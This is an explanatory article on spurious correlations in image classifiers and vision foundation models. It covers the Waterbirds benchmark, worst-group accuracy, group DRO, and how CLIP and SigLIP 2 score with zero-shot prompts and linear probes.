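# Spurious correlations in vision foundation models and the benchmarks that measure them

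## What a spurious correlation is and how an image model can come to use one

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a label and a property of the data that does not define the label. The link can fail on new data. Many standard examples come from image recognition, where researchers found spurious correlations first in small classifiers and later in vision foundation models. These models are image networks that a laboratory trains once on very large datasets and others reuse for many tasks.

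A model that must label a photograph of a duck on a forest path as "waterbird" or "landbird" can use the bird's features, such as its flat bill and webbed feet, or it can use the background. Most photographs of waterbirds show water and most photographs of landbirds don't, so a model that relies on the background will label most birds correctly but mislabel this duck as a landbird. The example of a waterbird on land comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Waterbirds, a test set made by pasting birds onto water and land backgrounds.

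The bird in this picture is the core feature, the part of the image that makes the label true. The background is the spurious attribute, a property that usually goes with the label but does not make it true. A model takes a shortcut when it uses the spurious attribute to predict the label. A model trained on images that contain a spurious correlation may not take the shortcut. Researchers also call shortcut use the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that it was responding to its questioners' involuntary movements.

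### Why training can settle on the wrong cue

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example. They trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. The first test couldn't reveal this because shape and location predicted the same label for every image.

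Nothing in the usual training procedure favours shape. Ordinary training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model parameters θ that make the average error over all n training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here x is an image, y its label, f the model and ℓ a penalty for wrong answers. The formula has no separate term for the background. If the background agrees with the label in 95% of the images, a rule based on it removes most of the error, and the few remaining images have little effect on the average. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), adds that in practice the model will rely on a spurious attribute when it is easier to learn, as a patch of blue is easier to learn than the shape of a bill.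 The survey also describes a "simplicity bias", a tendency of deep networks to learn the simpler pattern even when a more complex one predicts the label equally well.

More data will remove the correlations that are accidents of a small sample, but not those that also hold in the world, such as cows standing on grass. Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2020 that making a dataset larger by orders of magnitude does not eliminate shortcut opportunities, which is directly relevant to models that learn from hundreds of millions of web images.

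### When the background is evidence

Calling a correlation "spurious" is more a judgement about what the model is for than a description of a defect one could find by inspecting the data. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to chance or to a third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 relied on that causal meaning. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not generalise to unseen data. Another 104 objected that it was irrelevant to the task, and smaller numbers that it was harmful or that a human would not use it. Bell and Wang also point out that a non-causal correlation can be useful for prediction. The height of the tide does not cause moonlight, but the moon's phase affects both, so one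 predicts the other quite well.

Whether a bird's background is a spurious cue depends on the task. Birdwatchers count habitat among the four main cues for identifying a species, along with shape and size, colour pattern, and behaviour. In *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification*, Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen (2023) added habitat descriptions to the text that CLIP, a model described below, compares with each picture. This raised CLIP's accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Sagawa and colleagues cut the birds for Waterbirds out of the same collection, but in that task a model should ignore the background.

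In a control experiment, Nguyen and colleagues retrained a conventional image network on birds pasted onto habitats where the species does not live, which pushes the network to use the bird alone. Its accuracy fell by 0.55 points on ordinary CUB photographs and rose by 2.86 points on versions with the background blacked out. Both differences are small, but they are in the expected directions.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, take the objection further and dispute calling every frequent pairing of object and background spurious. They give two CLIP examples, one where the background helps and one where it misleads. CLIP labels a tight crop of a car "plug" but correctly labels the whole picture "car". It correctly labels a crop of an apple "apple" but labels the whole picture "tennis ball". They also cite an ImageNet experiment in which a classifier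 trained only on backgrounds recognised nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong, so a model that ignores backgrounds would lose a lot of useful information.

The objection is right about recognition in general, but it doesn't change the example of the duck on the path. If the task is to name the kind of bird wherever it stands, an answer that changes with the scenery is a mistake. Anyone who builds a test for spurious correlations has to decide beforehand whether the answer may depend on the scenery, and the result holds only for people who want the same thing from the model.

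### Encoders, CLIP and two ways to classify

Most large image models label an image in two steps. An encoder turns the image into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and a much simpler rule turns the embedding into a label. Shortcuts can enter at either step.

CLIP is a family of paired encoders, one for images and one for text, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. Training goes in batches of N pairs. The encoders embed all N images and all N texts, which gives N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. The measure of fit is cosine similarity: the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity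 of the N real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. For an image embedding uᵢ and text embeddings vⱼ, all scaled to length 1, the penalty for image i is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

where τ is a learned number that sets how sharply the model separates good fits from bad ones. A matching term asks each text to find its image, and the loss averages the two. With a batch of 32,768 pairs, every image must pick its own text out of 32,768. This is contrastive training. It rewards anything in the picture that helps to single out the right text, scenery included.

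The trained pair of encoders can then classify images for which it has seen no labelled examples. In zero-shot classification, the user writes a short text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and the model picks the class whose prompt lies closest to the image. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, write the rule as

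$$f(x)=\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal{Y}}\ \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

with φ_I the image encoder, φ_T the text encoder, t_c the prompt for class c and 𝒴 the set of classes. The duck on the path gets the wrong label if the trees in it pull its embedding nearer to the landbird prompt than the duck pulls it to the other.

The alternative is a linear probe. The user freezes the encoder, collects labelled images, and trains a linear classifier on their embeddings. For each class, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an image's embedding, and it predicts the class with the highest sum. Radford and colleagues preferred this to retraining the whole network when they compared encoders, because retraining can repair a poor embedding and so hide its faults.

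Zero-shot classification and linear probing expose a model to different correlations. Radford and colleagues reasoned that a zero-shot model should not exploit patterns peculiar to a test dataset, because it has not trained on that dataset. They warned in a footnote that it can still exploit patterns the dataset shares with the pretraining data. Water behind ducks is surely one such pattern. A linear probe uses the same embedding but also learns from its own labelled images, including whatever correlations they contain. In their 2021 experiment, a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven other collections of similar objects fell slightly. They asked whether the gain came from spurious correlations and said they had no confident answer.

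Three other kinds of encoder serve as comparisons for CLIP:

- Supervised ImageNet models learn from about 1.28 million photographs, each with one label out of 1,000; training fits the encoder and a linear classifier together to predict that label.
- DINOv2, from Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, learns from 142 million selected images without captions or labels. One copy of the network sees a crop or a partly masked image and must match the output of a second, slowly updated copy that sees a different crop or the unmasked image.
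- SigLIP 2, from Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, learns from images and web texts as CLIP does, but treats every possible pairing as a separate yes-or-no question. Its training adds a captioning task, and in the last fifth a matching task like DINOv2's.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

To detect a shortcut, a test has to evaluate the model separately on images that break the usual link between the label and the spurious attribute. A group is all the images that share one label and one value of each spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and a second spurious attribute with two values would make eight. The groups that break the link, such as waterbirds on land, are called minority groups because they are rare in the training data.

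Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst. If 𝒢 is the set of groups and D_g the test images in group g, then

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An invented test of 2,000 photographs shows how far this figure can lie from the average.

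| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Landbird on land | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |

The average accuracy is 95% and the worst-group accuracy is 30%. A model that ignored the birds and answered from the background would also get exactly 1,900 photographs right, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. A model that was right 95% of the time in every group would have the same average too, so the average can't be used to distinguish these three models.

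Sagawa and colleagues measured a gap of this kind on real portraits in 2019. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. After ordinary training, the network classified 94.8% of test images correctly, but only 41.1% of those in its worst group. They then trained the network to minimise the worst group's error instead of the average error, a method called group DRO. Combined with strong limits on how closely the network could fit its training data, this raised worst-group accuracy to between 86.7% and 88.3%.

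*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives the usual interpretation of such numbers: models that rely on spurious attributes do badly in their worst group, and models that rely on core features have more even accuracy across groups. But a group can be hard for reasons unrelated to the background, such as containing the species that look most alike. A group can also be so small that its result is imprecise. With 50 photographs, the 30% in the table has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Finally, the comparison is possible only if someone has already thought of the attribute, because the attribute defines the groups.

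### Three questions a test can ask

"Does the model rely on the background?" runs together three questions, and evidence for one often passes for evidence on another.

To test whether an embedding contains information about the background, one can train a linear probe to predict the background instead of the bird, or compare distances between embeddings. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP embeddings of composite pictures of cars. Pairs with the same class of car and the same type of background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. The average fell to 0.589 when only the background differed and to 0.584 when only the class of car differed. By this measure, the background affects the embedding almost as much as the class of car, which the classifier is supposed to recognise.

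Finding a feature in a model's representations does not show that the model's predictions depend on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that a probe can reliably recover a property from a language model even when the model cannot use that property for its task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists "the model uses it" among the conclusions that probing alone does not support.

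In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) used group DRO to train a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, yet a probe could predict the person's gender from its embeddings 92.5% of the time. They then froze the encoder and replaced its final classifier with a new one trained on the original, unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as after ordinary training, because the embeddings still contained the information a new classifier needed to take the shortcut. The network was small, but the result is worrying for vision foundation models, whose users repeatedly train new classifiers on the same encoder.

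The direct way to test whether a model depends on the background is to change the background, keep the bird, and see whether the model's answer changes. Heat maps that mark the "important" pixels are a poor substitute because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, some highlight features the model is insensitive to. Editing can also mislead, because a pasted bird brings hard edges and odd lighting, and the model may be reacting to those.

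How many errors the shortcut causes on realistic data depends on how often the link between bird and background breaks where people use the model. Suppose the invented classifier above is used in a place where half the birds of each kind stand on the "wrong" background. Its accuracy in each group would stay the same, but its average would fall from 95% to 68%. In a collection with almost no ducks on land, the same shortcut would cause few errors and might even help with blurred or distant birds. Pasted images can't show which of these situations is more common, because the experimenter chose the mixture. Natural photographs are better evidence of this, but they give the experimenter less control. A duck on a path may also be nearer the camera, in deeper shade or half hidden by leaves, and any of these could account for the error.

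## Waterbirds: birds pasted onto matching and mismatched backgrounds

Waterbirds is the standard first test of whether an image classifier relies on the background. Its designers chose the background of every picture, which let them control how often bird and background match in training and make the rare combinations common in the test set.

### The recipe

Sagawa and colleagues started from CUB, whose photographs come with masks marking the bird's pixels. They divided the 200 species into waterbirds and landbirds. The waterbirds are seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon), and every other species is a landbird. The rule is crude, since it counts CUB's kingfishers as landbirds.

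They then cut out each bird along its mask and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by scene. The water backgrounds came from the categories "ocean" and "natural lake", and the land backgrounds from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest". In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, they put half the birds of each class on each kind of background. The validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the length of training, is a random fifth of CUB's training photographs.

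| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 5,794 |

These are the sizes in the released dataset. The published script can generate variants with other proportions, but according to the notes in *group DRO*, the experiment's code repository, a new run will not recreate the released images because the random seeds differ. Scores on a regenerated copy are therefore not exactly comparable with published ones.

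### What a background-only classifier would score

A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water, and "landbird" otherwise, would correctly label 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%). On the test set, it would be right on exactly half the images. It would label every waterbird on land a landbird, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

Most papers would nevertheless give this classifier an average test accuracy of 95%. They follow Sagawa and colleagues in computing the accuracy of each group on the test images and then weighting it by the group's share of the training set:

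$$\text{average accuracy}=\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\mathrm{acc}_g$$

Here n_g is the number of training images in group g and n is 4,795. The test set has an artificially even split so that the rare groups can be measured, so an unweighted average over it would not show how the model does on new images like those it trained on. The weighted average does show this, and it can be compared with averages on datasets such as CelebA, where researchers cannot create more examples of a rare group. SpuCo, a later toolkit for building and evaluating such tests, uses the same weighting for the same reason.

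Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends heavily on how the groups are weighted. In slides about their experiment, Sagawa and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained network misclassified 0.4% of landbirds on land, 21% of landbirds on water, 40% of waterbirds on land and 5% of waterbirds on water. Weighting the groups by their share of the training set gives an average accuracy of 97.3%, while counting every test image equally gives 86.7%. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so classifying all of them correctly would raise the training-weighted average by less than half a percentage point.

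The weighted average is harder to justify for a model such as CLIP when it is used without training on Waterbirds, because the weights reflect group proportions in the Waterbirds training set. The four separate accuracies are more informative.

### How precise the worst-group figure is

The even split pays off in the smallest test group. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the group has n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

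$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.60 and n = 642, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 3.8 points either way. If the test set had kept the training proportions, only about 64 of its waterbirds would have been on land, and the margin would have been 12 points.

A margin of nearly four points is wider than many of the differences between competing methods. A lead of 1.4 points in this group means classifying nine more birds correctly. The formula also treats the photographs as independent, although many show the same species, and a network that misclassifies one gull probably misclassifies others. It also leaves out the variation between training runs, which can be large when the network has only 56 examples of a group to learn from.

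### The original experiment

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for 300 epochs. The model reached 100% training accuracy in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

The network labelled all 56 of those training images correctly, but its method didn't carry over to the 642 test images of the same kind. A large network can memorise a few dozen exceptions by their incidental details and go on using the background for everything else. So the shortcut didn't show up in the training accuracy, even when the researchers looked at each group separately.

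### Group DRO

The paper's main purpose was to study group DRO (short for group distributionally robust optimisation), and Waterbirds served as one of three test cases. The method minimises the worst group's error:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The sum is the average penalty within one group. The "max" is the highest of these averages, and training adjusts the parameters θ to make it as low as possible. A group of 56 images now matters as much as one of 3,498. The method also protects against any change in the proportions of the groups, because the penalty on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the groups' penalties and can't exceed the largest of them.

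Training becomes unstable if the network jumps from one worst group to another at every step, so the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step it picks a group at random, draws images from it, and computes the penalty ℓ on them. It multiplies the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1 again. Then it adjusts the network, by an amount proportional to the group's weight, to reduce the penalty on those images.

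Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, their penalties are 2.0 and 0.1, and η is 0.1. After one draw from each, the harder group has a weight of about 0.55 and the easier one about 0.45. If the harder group stays hard, its weight keeps growing and training emphasizes it more. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time.

The method requires someone to record the group of every training image. Sagawa and colleagues tested how exact those records have to be on the CelebA hair-colour task. In the records, they replaced the person's gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct records and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same settings. Rough records can apparently be good enough, as long as they include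 an attribute closely related to the spurious one.

### Why the network must not fit its training data perfectly

Group DRO can only act on errors in the training set. Once a network labels every training image correctly and with high confidence, the average penalty is close to zero in every group, and so is the highest of the four. The network then satisfies both the ordinary objective and the group DRO objective, so further training on either would barely change it.

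As this argument predicts, both methods had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 41.1%. The Waterbirds results fit the argument less well. The paper's text reports no improvement from group DRO under standard settings, but its results table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rising from 60.0% to 76.9%. A likely explanation is that many networks fit the training data perfectly, and the changing group weights steered training towards a better one before the penalties vanished.

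Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the perfect fit in two ways. In one, they strengthened the penalty on large parameters, λ‖θ‖², by raising λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0. In the other, they stopped training after a single pass through the data.

| Setting | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
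| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The same restrictions that helped group DRO hurt ordinary training badly. A network that cannot fit every training example has to make some errors, and errors on the 56 waterbirds on land lower average accuracy the least. Group DRO prevents the network from sacrificing that group to keep the average high. After one pass through the training data, the ordinary network was close to the hypothetical background-only classifier, which has 95% average accuracy and 0% accuracy on its worst group. The network seems to have learned the background first and the exceptions only later, if at all.

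The table also shows how much the improvement depends on the baseline. The increase from 6.7% to 86.0% comes from a comparison where ordinary training stopped after one pass, which is too early for good results. When the researchers tuned each method separately, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO, a gain of about 28 points.

Even with the strong penalty, the network's accuracy on its smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. To compensate, in the tuned version of group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues added a term, C/√n_g, to each group's loss before picking the highest. Here n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant chosen on the validation set. The term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Adding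 it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

Sampling the groups equally achieves most of the gain without group DRO. In the tuned comparison, the researchers also drew training images equally often from each of the four groups and reached 88.0% in the worst group. That is 24 of the 28 points, and the remaining difference is only about twice its standard error. For convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, some fixed weighting of the examples always leads to the group DRO solution. Neural networks are not convex, so this guarantee does not cover them, and the paper constructs a small example in which the best worst-case penalty is 0.6 but every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

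All the tuned figures benefit from the evenly split validation set, which the researchers used to pick the settings with the best worst-group accuracy. This set contains about 130 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. The researchers point out that a real, skewed dataset would normally have a skewed validation set too, which would make choosing settings harder and noisier.

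### A higher score does not always mean less use of the background

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) reran ordinary training and group DRO on Waterbirds with the same kind of network but a different training recipe. Ordinary training reached 74.1% accuracy in the worst group, 14 points above the 60.0% in the original experiment. Almost all of the new recipe's effect was on the rare groups, and accuracy on the common groups hardly changed, at 99.7% for landbirds on land and 95.9% for waterbirds on water. A paper that compares a new method with the old 60.0% may therefore credit the method with a gain that comes from the training recipe.

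The new experiment also tested directly how much the network depended on the background. Alavi replaced the scenery behind each test bird and counted how many of the network's answers changed.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Answers changed by a new background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 13.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 9.6% |
| Last layer retrained on group-labelled validation images | 92.2% | 8.4% |
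| Backgrounds replaced at random during training | 94.0% | 1.5% |

The last two methods differ by less than two points in worst-group accuracy, but retraining the last layer leaves the network more than five times as sensitive to the background as the other method does. Retraining spreads the errors evenly over the groups, which raises worst-group accuracy, but many of those errors still depend on the background. A classifier whose answers must not depend on the background therefore also needs the replacement test.

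The method in the last row had the advantage of using the birds' masks and the same cut-and-paste operation that produced the benchmark. Real applications seldom allow this. When Alavi used an image generator to repaint the backgrounds instead, worst-group accuracy was 80.0%, because many of the edits failed to turn a land scene into a water scene or the reverse.

### Wrong labels

The Western Meadowlark lives in grassland and the Western Wood Pewee in open woodland, and neither belongs to a family that the recipe counts as waterbirds. Yet *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists both as "water" in its class table, so the mistake was still appearing in October 2026. It probably comes from a case-insensitive text search for the listed names, since "Western" contains "tern". The same search would also label CUB's Eastern Towhee as a waterbird.

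CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so two mislabelled species account for about 29 images in each of the two waterbird groups, or 4.5% of the group's 642 images. Including the towhee raises the share to nearly 7%.

The effect of these wrong labels on a score depends on whether the model was trained on Waterbirds. A network trained on meadowlarks labeled "waterbird" can learn the mistake. A zero-shot model may correctly classify a meadowlark in a forest as a landbird, which the benchmark counts as an error on a waterbird on land. In the results, this looks just like reliance on the background. The wrong labels can lower a zero-shot model's accuracy by about 4.5 points in the group where it is probably weakest, which makes comparisons with trained networks unfair. Since the species of every bird is known, this is easy to fix by moving the mislabeled species to the landbirds, or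 leaving them out, and recomputing the accuracies. Leaving them out is cleaner for a trained network, because changing the labels would also require new training data.

### Mixed scenes, pasted edges and two classes

Places gives one label to a whole scene, but a photograph of a natural lake often has a wooded shore, and a large bird may cover most of the water. A background labeled as water can then look like land. If one background in ten looked like the opposite kind, the background-only classifier would score 10% in the rare groups instead of 0%, and 90% in the common ones instead of 100%. Mixed scenes therefore make a model's dependence on the background look smaller than it is. Sorting the backgrounds by what remains visible around the bird would reduce the problem.

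The pasting has less predictable effects. All four groups consist of pasted birds, so a hard outline alone cannot explain why a model does worse on one group than on another. But masks are rarely exact. A gull pasted onto a bamboo forest may keep a thin rim of sea from its original photograph, and a model could use that rim to get the right answer without recognising the gull. This would raise scores in the rare groups. Pasting may also lower an encoder's scores in all four groups if it learned from ordinary photographs, because a bird floating among bamboo stems looks unlike those photographs.

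There is some evidence that models can detect the artificial look of the images. Alavi used one model to caption Waterbirds images and another to look for differences between the waterbirds that a network classified most confidently and those that were hard for it to classify. One suggested difference was "digital alterations and superimpositions", but it was the weakest of the eight suggestions for that class, far behind "a sea background". The CounterAnimal test set avoids the artificial look by using natural photographs.

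Waterbirds has only two classes, which limits what its score can measure. A background's influence on the model affects the score only if it is strong enough to switch the answer between waterbird and landbird. If the model had to choose among 200 species, a weaker influence might be enough to make it mistake one kind of gull for another. Spawrious, another benchmark in Alavi's experiments, has four classes of dog in several kinds of landscape, so a background there can mislead a model towards more than one wrong class.

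Because Waterbirds has only two classes, a general preference for one of them is also easy to mistake for a background shortcut. A classifier that answers "landbird" to every picture gets 78% of the test images right. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, the same as the background-only classifier's, even though it ignores the background. The two differ only in the other groups, where the constant classifier also fails on every waterbird on water and the background-only classifier gets all of those right.

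## CLIP and SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds, before and after repair

When an encoder classifies the Waterbirds test images zero-shot, any reliance on the background must come from its pretraining or the prompts. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, ran this test on medium-sized versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2 (ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image in patches of 16 × 16 pixels). CLIP, trained on the public LAION-2B collection of captioned web images, classified 74.5% of the test images correctly but only 51.3% in its worst group. SigLIP 2 classified 72.4% correctly overall and 50.9% in its worst group. Both worst-group accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

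An older test had a much better result. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, measured the accuracy of OpenAI's original CLIP in each group:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The mismatched background lowers accuracy by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 points for landbirds, so this model uses the background too. But its worst-group accuracy is 70.1%, almost 19 points higher than the 2026 result for CLIP.

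### Why the zero-shot scores differ so much

The two tests used different weights and prompts, and the prompts probably matter more. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the weights and test images fixed and changed only the template around the class names, such as "a photo of a …". The table gives worst-group accuracy for five contrastively trained models. The last column is for a selection method explained below.

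| Model | 80 templates averaged | One random template | Template chosen for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 48.4% | 45.8% | 41.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 23.5% | 34.2% | 46.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 33.3% | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| ALIGN | 46.1% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| AltCLIP | 29.6% | 34.1% | 42.6% |

For CLIP ViT-B/32, changing only the template moves the score by more than 22 points. Results from different laboratories vary about as much. For CLIP ViT-L/14, *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 25.7%, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports 26.5%, and *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) reports 45.3%. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* gives "a photo of a waterbird." as an example of its prompts, and *SegDebias* uses nearly the same words, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

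Changing the prompt template can change the worst-group score without changing how much the background matters. The model answers "waterbird" when an image's similarity to the waterbird prompt minus its similarity to the landbird prompt is positive. Suppose this difference averages +0.020 for waterbirds on water, −0.005 for waterbirds on land, −0.015 for landbirds on water and −0.040 for landbirds on land. Changing the background moves the difference by 0.025 for both kinds of bird. Another template might add 0.010 to every image. The average for waterbirds on land would then rise to +0.005 and worst-group accuracy would rise, but the background would still move the difference by 0.025. A zero-shot worst-group score therefore combines the background's influence with a general tendency to favour one class. Comparing the same kind of bird on both backgrounds, as in the table from Ranasinghe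 and colleagues, helps to separate the two.

Species names may explain much of the 70.1%. Ranasinghe and colleagues prompted their own models, and probably OpenAI's, with the names of the CUB species, such as "Laysan Albatross" and "Downy Woodpecker". They averaged the text embeddings within each class and added a third class called "background", so that image regions resembling it would not count. Species names describe the bird, whereas "waterbird" is an uncommon word that contains "water". The researchers warn that their results vary substantially with the prompts. Their list also classes the Western Meadowlark as a landbird, along with the other species that Waterbirds probably mislabels, which may have lowered the model's score by a few points.

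Average accuracies are even harder to compare, because the studies weight the groups differently. Zhang and Ré report an average of 93.5% for a classifier with 7.9% in its worst group. If every test image counted equally, that average could not exceed about 90%, because even the smallest group contains 11% of the test images and the classifier gets 92% of its worst group wrong. They must have weighted the groups by their share of the training set. Zaazou and Thomas appear to count every test image equally, since their CLIP model's accuracies of 76% on landbirds and 68% on waterbirds combine to about 74%.

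### Choosing the prompt by the difference between class scores

The method in the last column of the table, SAGE, picks a template for each image. For template j, it computes a separation score, the image's highest class similarity minus its lowest:

$$\sigma_j(x)=\max_{c}\cos\big(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(t_{j,c})\big)-\min_{c}\cos\big(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(t_{j,c})\big)$$

Here t_{j,c} is template j filled with the name of class c. SAGE labels the image using the template with the highest separation score. Suppose an image shows a duck on a forest path. One template gives similarities of 0.240 to "waterbird" and 0.245 to "landbird", and another gives 0.262 and 0.248. The separation scores are 0.005 and 0.014, so SAGE uses the second template and correctly labels the duck a waterbird.

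With two classes, the separation score only measures how strongly the model prefers one answer, and that answer can be wrong. If a third template gave the duck 0.230 for "waterbird" and 0.260 for "landbird", SAGE would choose that template and mislabel the duck. Ye and colleagues argue that a prompt entangled with the background brings the class scores close together, while a prompt that captures the bird itself drives them apart, but a background-entangled prompt can also drive them apart. Their own proof assumes a case like this, in which the background pushes the probability of the correct class close to zero.

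The results are similarly mixed. Compared with a random template, SAGE gains between 8 and 12 points on three models, makes almost no difference on ALIGN and loses 4.5 points on CLIP ResNet-50. The researchers also found that templates with higher separation scores have better worst-group accuracy, but they checked this on CelebA, not Waterbirds. Users can apply SAGE without knowing what the shortcut is, but they can't count on an improvement.

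### Linear probes

A linear probe needs no prompts, but it learns from the Waterbirds training images, including the link between bird and background. Zaazou and Thomas trained probes on the standard set and measured worst-group accuracy of 61.6% with CLIP and 67.4% with SigLIP 2, both at least 10 points above the zero-shot figures. The 5% of training images that break the link seem to have helped. When they trained on a version where bird and background always matched, worst-group accuracy fell to 24.5% for CLIP and 21.9% for SigLIP 2, less than half the zero-shot figures.

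The choice of pretraining data made little difference when probes replaced prompts. Zaazou and Thomas trained probes on four CLIP ViT-B/16 encoders, each pretrained on a different dataset (OpenAI's collection, LAION, MetaCLIP or DataComp). On the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, all four had a worst-group accuracy between 19.6% and 22.3%, with standard deviations of two to four points. With scores this low, differences between the encoders might be visible only in an easier test.

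Zhang and Ré found 65.9% for a probe on CLIP ViT-L/14 but 7.9% for one on CLIP ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 result is an outlier, since Zhu and colleagues report 56.8% to 66.5% for three other CLIP encoders, including the closely related ResNet-101. That probe may have stopped learning before it fitted the exceptions, as happened when Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after one pass.

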